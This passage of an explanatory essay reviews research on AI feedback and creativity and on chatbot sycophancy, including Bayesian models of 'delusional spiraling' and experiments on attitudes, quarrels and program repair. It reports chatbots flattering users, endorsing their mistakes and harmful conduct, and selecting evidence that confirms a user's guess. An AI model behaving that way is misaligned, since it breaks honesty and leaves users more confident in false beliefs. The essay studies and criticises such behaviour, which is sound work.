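AI can also judge people's ideas without contributing any. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) used trained models to assess ideas as people produced them. They ran one experiment online with 554 people of varying expertise and another in a year-long museum exhibit with 36,198 participants. People proposed solutions to real-world problems or drew sketches, and the feedback significantly improved the originality of both. However,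 even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant in a sample as large as the museum's, so significance alone does not show how much the feedback helped.

The researchers also studied how the feedback worked, using mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. Part of the gain in originality passed through changes in how people rated the originality of their own ideas. This suggests that feedback helped by changing people's standards, as well as by pointing out particular weak ideas. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself, because the researchers could randomly assign feedback but not people's ratings of their own ideas. Something else may have changed both the ratings and the ideas.

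A related experiment from CREO, a creativity laboratory in Montreal, makes the explanation less certain. Automated feedback again raised originality over the first two trials, and the improvement lasted into a third trial after the feedback stopped. But people who received feedback did not become more accurate at judging their own originality. Both groups were already fairly accurate, so they may have had little room to improve. Feedback may also have made people more demanding without making them better judges.

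These results give some reason to hope that honest evaluation need not stifle creativity. They don't necessarily conflict with Diehl and Stroebe's findings about audiences, which concerned the number of ideas rather than their originality. An automated score may also feel less threatening than an audience of classmates, or be more useful because it arrives in time for the person to try again.

Originality is only part of quality, though, since an original idea can still be impractical. In the CREO experiment, the originality scores came from language models and from semantic distance, a measure of how far apart two pieces of text are in meaning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people learning what raises these scores.

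### Critique and revision over repeated tasks

Most of these experiments gave people a single task or a short series, so they may not show what happens once someone gets used to an AI. Rice Business Wisdom's *What's the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?* describes research by Jing Zhou of Rice University, Yingyue Luna Luan and Yeun Joon Kim that followed people for longer. In the first of their three studies, people spent ten rounds working on social and environmental problems such as climate change, either alone or with a chatbot. Independent evaluators rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness.

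The people who used the chatbot scored significantly higher at first, but they did not improve. Those working alone got better with practice and had caught up by the seventh round. A comparison of only the first one or two rounds would have shown only the AI's advantage.

The researchers then analysed hundreds of conversations to find out why the chatbot's users had stopped improving. People readily accepted its ideas, but they mostly proposed something and waited for a response, or asked for more ideas. They spent less and less effort on "idea co-development", the researchers' term for working with the AI to criticise an idea, combine it with others, reframe the problem and revise. According to the University of Cambridge, this was the only way of working with the AI that raised creativity.

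The woman with the tool-lending app, for example, might ask the chatbot what would happen if a borrowed saw injured somebody. She could then limit the service to hand tools, tell the chatbot how much money she has, and ask it to test the plan again. This takes longer than asking for ten more app ideas, but it deals with a problem that new ideas would not address.

In the final study of *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, researchers taught one group to work this way. That group's creativity improved significantly from task to task, while a group without the instructions did not improve. This is good evidence that people can learn to use an AI more productively, but weaker evidence for criticism in particular, because the instructions covered feedback and refinement together and the other group received no alternative training. The advice also depends on getting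 real criticism from the AI, since a chatbot that praises every revision would give the user little help in improving the idea.

Results from a workplace also suggest that the benefit depends on how people think while using AI. Sun (2025), in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, notes that most earlier research had used isolated tasks online or in laboratories, so the experiment took place at a technology consulting firm in China, with 250 employees from departments such as sales, technology and administration. Access to AI alone did not make employees more creative, according to PsyPost's *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies*. In a smaller test, 17 of 20 people had better ideas on average with *FlexMind* (2025), a purpose-built tool that sets out the trade-offs of each idea, than with a comparison tool.

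### Do people share more when the listener is an AI?

One argument for chatbots as creative partners is that people feel less judged by them and so share more, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. If so, a chatbot might help people voice odd ideas whether or not it offers praise.

Interviews support the first half of this argument, that people feel less judged. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle difficulties with friends, partners or relatives. Many said they felt less pressure asking AI than asking another person. One man said that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour. Another worried that friends would grow impatient if he repeated himself, and said that an AI never would.

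Several of the people interviewed also wanted to avoid validation. They complained that friends and family backed them unconditionally, and they went to AI for an opinion they thought would be neutral, though chatbots often side with the user. Their complaints suggest that people can value an AI for its patience and privacy without wanting it to agree with them. But the researchers looked for people who already used AI in this way, and the interviews were about relationships, so they don't show how often people share a business plan or a poem with AI that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

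*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports experiments on the feeling of being judged. Its six studies had 3,341 participants in total, and the first three examined fear of negative evaluation. Participants thought about or discussed minor upsets, such as a rude remark, and received support from an AI or a human. In some of the studies, they only believed that the support came from an AI or a human. Those who received AI support reported less fear of negative evaluation, which was associated with greater well-being.

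Raveendhran and Foulk's explanation for this is that people worry less about an AI's opinion because they assume it has little capacity for feeling and no social motive to think badly of them. The explanation is plausible for ideas too, but the experiments tested only emotional support, which the researchers distinguish from support that offers an evaluation. They measured what people reported about themselves immediately afterwards, not how many ideas people shared or how good those ideas were.

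If people are less afraid of an AI because its opinion seems to carry no social weight, they may also find its criticism easier to ignore, much as people discounted Nemeth's devil's advocates. A chatbot could therefore be more useful as an audience for early drafts than as a critic of later ones.

In *IdeaBot*, Hwang and Won (2021) ran three experiments in which people generated ideas with a partner over text chat. They varied whether the partner was a chatbot or a human, and which of the two people believed it was. People produced more ideas when they believed their partner was a chatbot, and said they could express themselves more freely. This fits the theory that people fear a machine's judgement less, but they might also have done more of the work themselves because they expected little from a chatbot. That expectation was reasonable in 2021, and people who now think chatbots are highly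 capable may behave differently.

Shin, Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots*, gave 48 participants private chatrooms, partly so that they would not worry about criticism from their group. A chatbot passed ideas and opinions between the rooms. The participants built on one another's ideas and narrowed them down to a few satisfying ones. Both versions of the chatbot used private rooms, so comparing them cannot show whether privacy made people bolder.

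### Chatbots that encourage or criticise

To learn whether validation improves ideas, researchers have to vary how supportive the AI is. Julian Just registered an experiment that does this, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (2025). Participants discuss an idea with one of four chatbots: a supportive "angel's advocate", a critical "devil's advocate", one that debates both sides, or one with no special role. In four of the eight conditions, participants rate the idea before and after the conversation, and in the other four they rate it only afterwards.

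The plan was to collect 800 evaluations from people who work in the idea's field and 150 from business students, with each person evaluating one idea. The measures include people's ratings, their confidence, and whether the conversation moves their ratings closer to the group average. Two of the hypotheses filed with the trial are that a balanced conversation will improve judgements more than the other kinds, and that a supportive one will improve them only when the person initially rated the idea too low.

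Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but the registry entry, last updated that October, lists no results. The trial measures how well people judge ideas, so its results won't show whether they go on to produce better ones. Agreement with the average is also an imperfect test of judgement, since a group can share the same mistake about an unusual idea.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users and measured the quality of the users' work. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other. A separate language model, which had access to the solutions, identified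 the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot endorsed those misconceptions, while the other corrected them.

With the agreeable chatbot, students were less likely to correct their mistaken beliefs, spent more time following unhelpful advice, and ended up with worse programs. Yet they rated both chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them.

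The result is a clear warning about agreement, but a small experiment on repairing programs provides only limited evidence about creative work. Each program had known faults, whereas a novel or a new business may have no single right answer. More importantly, the researchers designed the agreeable chatbot to be less accurate as well as more validating whenever a student was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that endorsing mistakes does harm, but it did not test a chatbot that warmly calls an idea promising and then describes its faults accurately.

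Other comparisons vary the level of encouragement but measure something other than the quality of ideas. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers told one version of a chatbot to lead with agreement and to look for the strongest reasons the user might be right before raising any concern. They wanted to study how users evaluate such a chatbot in everyday tasks. PsyPost's *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* describes a study of learning that compared encouraging remarks with questions that made students reflect on what they understood.

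People can feel more creative without having better ideas. In *VizCrit* (2026), 36 novice designers tried different kinds of automated feedback. Those who received ready-made solutions felt more creative, but the researchers suspect that a sense of progress inflated this feeling. A sense of progress could easily inflate ratings of a supportive chatbot too.

None of these experiments varies only the amount of encouragement and then measures the quality of people's ideas. The evidence is considerably better for rewriting, questions, scoring and repeated revision, none of which requires the AI to call an idea good. A direct test of validation would give two groups the same advice, add approval for only one, and ask independent judges to rate the ideas each group produced next.

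## How can agreement raise confidence without bringing anyone closer to the truth?

In the programming experiment by Bo and colleagues, the agreeable chatbot endorsed students' mistakes and, unsurprisingly, their programs got worse. Two mathematical models from 2026 show how someone can go wrong even when every fact the chatbot gives her is true and she weighs each one sensibly. The users in these models follow the rules of probability perfectly, but most of them are mistaken about where their evidence comes from.

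### How evidence should change a belief

Both models use Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false).

Suppose the woman with the tool-lending app thinks it has an even chance of success, or odds of 1 to 1. She asks a neighbour, who says he would use it. If 60% of neighbours would say this about an app that is going to succeed, and 40% about one that is going to fail, his answer multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she should now be 60% confident. A second neighbour who says yes would raise that to about 69%, while one who says no would divide her odds by 1.5.

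But this depends on how she came to talk to that neighbour. If a chatbot had picked him because he was already keen, he would have said yes whether or not the app would succeed. She would learn nothing from his answer, and her odds shouldn't change. If she doesn't know how the chatbot picked him, she will still multiply them by 1.5.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who has several possible explanations for something and believes each to some degree. She tells the chatbot one of them, and is more likely to choose one she believes more strongly. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and give her an example from the world. After enough examples, she would settle on whichever of her explanations fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her an example of what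 she would see if her guess were right. She mistakes this for independent evidence and updates her beliefs.

On average, her beliefs go nowhere. To see why, write P(h) for her belief in explanation h, and P(d | h) for the probability of seeing example d if h is true. Before the chatbot replies, she expects to see d with probability

P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h), summed over all her explanations.

The chatbot's reply depends on which explanation she happens to voice, and she voices each one with probability P(h). So the chatbot produces d with exactly the probability she expected. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in h after seeing d is P(d | h) · P(h) ÷ P(d). To get her average new belief, multiply this by the probability of seeing d and add up over all possible examples:

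Σ P(d) · [P(d | h) · P(h) ÷ P(d)] = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h).

The P(d) terms cancel, and since the probabilities of all the examples under h add up to one, the average is the belief she started with. If she were wrong, evidence from the world would arrive with different frequencies from the ones she expected, and that difference would correct her, but the sycophantic chatbot removes it.

Suppose there are two explanations, A and B, and she believes A at 60%. A certain kind of example turns up 60% of the time if A is true and 40% if B is true. The chatbot shows her that kind of example 52% of the time, which raises her belief in A to about 69%. The other 48% of the time, it shows her the opposite kind, which lowers her belief in A to 50%. On average, her belief in A stays at 60%.

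Each user, however, grows surer of her guess because she keeps receiving examples that fit it. If a hundred people start 60% confident in A, about 60 of them will eventually be almost certain of A and about 40 almost certain of B. The group's average confidence in A is still about 60%, but everyone feels that they have learned something. If B is true, most of them are now almost certain of something false, and the rest are right only because they happened to guess B.

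The exact balance depends on users voicing their explanations in proportion to their beliefs. If they always voiced their favourite, the average would drift toward it. In the example above, one round would raise average belief in A from 60% to about 61.5%, even if A were false.

### The 2-4-6 task

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of a puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each one, the experimenter said whether it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and then to test triples like 8-10-12. These always fitted the real rule too, so people became more confident in their wrong guess.

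In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), 21 of the 29 participants eventually found the rule, but only 6 got it right the first time they announced it. Those 6 had tested nearly two triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, while those who were wrong had tested about one that broke it for every four that fitted.

Psychologists often call this confirmation bias, but *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that much of it is better described as a positive test strategy, which means testing cases you expect to fit your guess. This strategy can be sensible. If the hidden rule had been "even numbers going up by two, all below ten", then testing 8-10-12 would have exposed the mistake at once. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because then every example that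 fits the guess also fits the truth.

In Wason's puzzle, people chose their own tests. Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, choose the examples instead, so that they could vary how it selected them. They recruited 557 people online and told them to work out a rule with the chatbot's help. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely the guess was to be right from 0 to 100. They then did the same for two more triples from the chatbot. All the triples it was told to choose obeyed the true rule, so it misled people only by what it selected.

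| Chatbot | How it was set up | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even-number triples from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Chose triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Chose triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the task with no instructions about triples or tone | 5.9% |

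People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random triples. Yet their confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first guess and the last. Over the same period, confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who used the confirming chatbot, fell by 20.6 among those who used the disconfirming chatbot, and fell by 56.8 among those who saw random triples. Most people in every group were wrong at the end, so losing confidence was usually the right response.

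These results fit the model well, but the evidence for the effects on discovery is much weaker than the evidence for the effects on confidence. The clearest test of the theory compares confirming with disconfirming examples, and the difference in discovery between them was not statistically significant. The difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The largest difference, between default and random, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

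More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left were the ones who felt lost, the random group's success rate is too high. But this can't explain much of the gap. Even if 16% of that group had left before giving a final guess, and all of them would have failed, its success rate would still be about 25%.

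The agreeable chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, yet its users found the rule twice as often as users of the default chatbot. With roughly a hundred people in each group, this difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that praise stopped people from finding the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more, which is a problem for users who judge a chatbot by its tone.

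Random triples also led to twice as many discoveries as triples chosen to contradict people. A chatbot that always contradicts the user still selects evidence based on her guess, so she doesn't see a representative sample of the evidence. Someone who tells a chatbot to attack her business plan may therefore learn less than someone who asks it how similar businesses usually fare.

Batista and Griffiths suggest that an ordinary chatbot may choose confirming examples without being asked because it treats a request for help as a request to verify the guess, or because preference training has rewarded agreement. Language models also tend to test their own guesses this way. When Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 of them a version of Wason's puzzle, most of the triples the models tested fitted their current guess. Among the models that reason at length before answering, prompts to consider opposites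 or counterexamples raised the success rate from 42% to 56%.

The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. A person who has spent months on a theory starts with much stronger beliefs, which might make her harder to influence or more receptive to confirmation.

### A conversation of a hundred rounds

The user in Batista and Griffiths's model never hears from the outside world once she starts talking to the sycophantic chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, consider a chatbot that gives impartial evidence some of the time. Their user is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

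1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The bot privately receives two new facts, such as the result of a study and a news report about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. With probability π, the bot responds sycophantically, with whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
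4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot supports whatever she said last, with no goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous. Its rate of sycophancy, π, ranges from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always sycophantic).

The simulated user began 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, and each fact had a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted how often the user at any point became at least 99% confident of this false belief, and called that outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

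They started with a naive user, who assumes the bot is impartial, and a bot that could make up facts when it was being sycophantic. With π = 0, very few users spiralled, and those few had been unlucky with the facts. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and rose to 50% at π = 1. An always-sycophantic bot that invents its evidence gives the user no information about the world, so she is equally likely to end up certain of either answer. This matches the result that average belief stays at its starting point.

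Some of this harm comes from false information in general. To isolate that part, the researchers also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Users of this bot spiralled too, but less often at every value of π above zero. Unlike random errors, a sycophantic bot's errors build on each other, because they change what the user says next and so what the bot supports next.

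Developers try to stop chatbots from making things up by having them look up and cite sources. In the model, limiting the bot to true facts reduced the rate of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose the fact that best supported the user's opinion. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knows exactly how the sycophantic strategy works but doesn't know π, how often the bot uses it. In each round she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and π. If the bot keeps agreeing with her however often she changes her mind, she concludes that it is sycophantic and gives its claims less weight.

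Warned users spiralled far less often than naive ones. With a bot that could invent facts, their risk was significantly above the impartial level when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it began to fall at 0.6. Users can tell when a bot is very sycophantic, but a moderately sycophantic one is useful often enough that they keep listening to it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can get more convictions even from a judge who knows the strategy.

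With both remedies together, the rate was lower than for a naive user at every value of π, but it still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial level from π = 0.2. Warned users were more at risk from the bot that could only select true facts than from the one that could invent facts, probably because selection is harder for a suspicious user to detect.

The remaining risk for warned users is small, however, and probability theory sets a limit on it. If someone starts at even odds and has an accurate model of her source, evidence that makes a false view look 99 times as likely as the true one can turn up in at most about one in 99 conversations. For the warned user, this limit applies to the average risk across the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. The risk can be higher at some of those rates, but most warned users do not spiral.

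### Is a spiral guaranteed?

Popular accounts have overstated this result. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals became more likely, but United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* says the model proves the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first. Even in the worst case, with naive users and a bot that always flatters and can invent evidence, half of the users did not spiral into the false belief. Initial scepticism also helped, since spirals were less common when users started out more confident of the truth.

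The word "ideal" in the title can also mislead, because the naive user is ideal only in how she calculates. She is completely certain that the bot is impartial, and no amount of agreement can make her doubt it, whereas a careful person would usually grow suspicious. The warned user is closer to what most people would call rational, and she does much better.

Chandra and colleagues nevertheless argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, we should not be surprised if real people are too. This is plausible, but real people may not respond to confirmation as strongly as ideal reasoners do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's opinion and could revise their estimate. Once they were more than about 62% confident that someone was over 21, hearing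 the AI agree made almost no difference on average. They revised their estimates much more when the AI contradicted a confident belief.

If people responded to a chatbot's arguments in the same way, many would stop growing more confident long before reaching 99%. But the AI in that experiment gave only a one-line verdict, while a chatbot can give a new reason every time. Also, fewer than half of the participants showed this levelling-off individually.

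### A worked example

The start of a spiral can be calculated by hand from the settings that Chandra and colleagues chose. The figures in this example come from that calculation, not from their reported results.

Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing toward the false view. If the false view were right, these chances would be reversed. A naive user therefore multiplies her odds on the false view by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 whenever she hears a fact in its favour, and divides them by 1.5 whenever she hears one against it. If she hears twelve more facts for it than against it, her odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, which raises her confidence in the false view from 50% to just over 99%.

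Suppose the bot is always sycophantic but limited to true facts. When she voices the false view, it reports a false-leaning fact if at least one of its two facts leans that way. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, compared with 0.40 for an impartial bot. When she voices the true view, the bot reports a false-leaning fact only if both facts lean that way, which has a chance of 0.4² = 0.16.

If she voices the false view with probability p, the overall chance that the next fact leans toward it is

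0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p.

At the start, p is 0.5 and the chance that the next fact leans false is 0.40, the same as with an impartial bot, so on average the conversation first moves her toward the truth. But the chance rises as she becomes more convinced of the false view, and it passes one half when p reaches about 0.71. Beyond that point, the conversation moves her toward error on average. Three more false-leaning facts than true-leaning ones are enough to take her past it, because they raise her confidence in the false view to 77%.

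If the conversation had no length limit, about 15% of users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false view, compared with about 0.8% of those talking to an impartial bot. Among users who get three more facts for the false view than against it, the share who reach 99% is about 57%. Early luck therefore matters a great deal, and two equally sensible people can ask the same bot the same question and become almost certain of opposite answers.

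The tipping point depends on how often the bot is sycophantic and whether it can invent facts. The table shows how confident a user must be in the false view before the next fact is more likely than not to support that view.

| Rate of sycophancy (π) | Bot limited to true facts | Bot that can invent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.3 | no tipping point | 73% |
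| 0.1 | no tipping point | no tipping point |

Chandra and colleagues suggest that π lies between 0.5 and 0.7 for leading chatbots. They base this on SycEval, which measures how often a model gives in to rebuttals rather than how often it selects evidence to please, so the estimate is very rough. If it is about right, limiting a chatbot to true facts makes a large difference, since a user would have to be 80% to 92% convinced of something false before her beliefs would be expected to drift further from the truth. The people most at risk would be those who already believe the falsehood when they start the conversation.

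When there is no tipping point, the facts point towards the truth on average, whatever the user believes. Some users still spiral into false beliefs, because a sycophantic bot is slower than an impartial one to correct the effect of a chance run of misleading facts.

### Friends, outside checks and motives

In both models, the user learns only from the chatbot once the conversation starts. Most people also talk to friends, read, and sometimes test an idea by trying it. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much this might help. If a user gets more than about 58% of her facts from impartial sources, and the rest from an always-sycophantic bot that is limited to true facts, the tipping point disappears. This assumes that she weights every source equally and that her friends are impartial, which they often aren't.

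The share of a person's evidence that comes from the chatbot can also grow over time. Chandra and colleagues note that people in real spirals often spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others, which their model leaves out. Someone who stops seeing friends loses the people most likely to disagree with her as the chatbot's influence grows.

Real chatbots may also give users more of the opposing case than the models assume. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a chatbot offered 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet on average moved their decisions away from those leanings. If people had already thought of most of the arguments on their own side, the opposing arguments may have been the only ones that told them much they didn't know.

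The users in both models also care only about the truth, but the woman with the tool-lending app wants it to succeed. She might ask leading questions, skim the objections, or stop asking once she gets the answer she hoped for. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds such a motive to a model of belief. It multiplies how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by how much the user likes flattery. Below a critical value of this product, the user's scepticism keeps pulling her back toward doubt. Above it, doubt becomes unstable, and a slight leaning grows into a fixed conviction.

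Because the two quantities multiply, reducing either one weakens the loop, so a user who doesn't care for flattery would be fairly safe even with a very sycophantic chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues also show that strong, genuine evidence can reverse a false belief. In their model, though, that evidence comes through the chatbot, and it can no longer correct the belief if the chatbot selects only sources that suit the user. They did not fit the model to data from real people, so it can't be used to estimate how much evidence anyone would need.

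Neither of the two main models allows for the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, each reply depends on the user's latest opinion, so the bot would switch sides as soon as she did. A real chatbot's input also includes its own earlier messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages influenced its later ones more than the user influenced the chatbot or the chatbot influenced the user. These were severe cases, and the method can show only that some messages predict later ones. But if the pattern is general, a chatbot may keep defending a user's original idea after she starts to doubt it.

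## Do people's beliefs and self-estimates change after talking with a flattering AI?

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a flattering chatbot can make a sensible user almost certain of something false within a hundred rounds. Experiments with real people are much shorter, and their results conflict. Several found that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot held more extreme opinions, felt surer they were right, or corrected fewer of their mistakes. But a study of 30 decisions found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared the flattering chatbot with different things.

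### Political opinions and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, then rated both again after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate people's views and another to question those views. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

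According to Tech Policy Press, talking to the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. The chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

The disagreeable chatbot seems to have had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues report that it lowered both extremity and certainty, with extremity falling 2.28 points relative to the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann, who review the same work, write more cautiously that chatbots told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Attitudes may therefore have changed little in some of the comparisons behind the average effect.

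The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided evidence and validation separately. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the flattering and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. The flattering chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

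This finding matches the 2-4-6 experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. But the finding comes from comparing flattering chatbots with disagreeable ones, so supporting facts may have strengthened people's opinions, opposing facts may have weakened them, or both.

After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The conversations were about politics, not the participants' abilities, so hearing their opinions approved apparently improved how they saw themselves. Slightly higher self-ratings on a questionnaire are far from clinical grandiosity, but they could still matter to someone with a new theory, because people who think they are unusually clever have one more reason to trust their next idea.

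### Quarrels

It is hard to tell whether someone's view of gun control has become more or less accurate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels, where outsiders can at least give an opinion on who behaved badly.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of these posts on average, and the harmful actions 47% of the time.

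The study's best-known figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do, could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats it as a relative increase, saying a model is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more", which would be about 58% if the increase is relative. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If 48 is the average difference in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions. The rates for advice and harmful actions leave out replies that took no explicit side, so users would see open endorsement less often than either number suggests.

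The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

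Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was among people who received the sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
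| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. That experiment had no outside judgement of who was right, so it shows that people became more certain they were right but can't show whether they were mistaken. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error, if one accepts the forum's judgement.

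These experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery, because every chatbot either endorsed the user's conduct or disapproved of it, and nobody made a judgement without AI. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutrality as approval. A chatbot that declines to give a verdict may therefore still validate the user.

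A friendlier, more human tone made no significant difference to people's judgements, and neither did telling them that a person, not an AI, wrote the reply. Omissions may have mattered more. The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and leaving it out is another form of one-sided evidence.

### Mistakes about a program

Bo and colleagues could measure accuracy directly because they had planted the errors that their 24 students were trying to fix. Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the program, six of them true, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers scored confidence in a correct belief as positive and confidence in a mistaken one as negative.

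The corrective chatbot improved these scores, but the agreeable one did not. Among students who used AI less in daily life, scores were about 22 points lower with the agreeable chatbot than with the corrective one, after adjusting for their initial beliefs. Among heavy users, the gap was only about 4 points. The sample was small, so this difference between light and heavy users should be tested with more students.

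The agreeable chatbot did harm by leaving students' mistaken beliefs in place, rather than by introducing new errors. The number of correct beliefs was much the same with either chatbot, and neither had much effect on beliefs that were already right. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, so the difference probably came from the chatbots' replies.

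With the corrective chatbot, students' programs achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every planted error would have brought, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely with both chatbots.

### Decisions that moved the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that worked without AI, which neither Cheng's team nor Bo's did, and they studied a much wider range of choices. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made 10 of 30 possible decisions. They decided, for example, how much money to put in a fund, how much of $3 to give a stranger, how many dull counting jobs to take on for pay, and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Many of the decisions had real money at stake.

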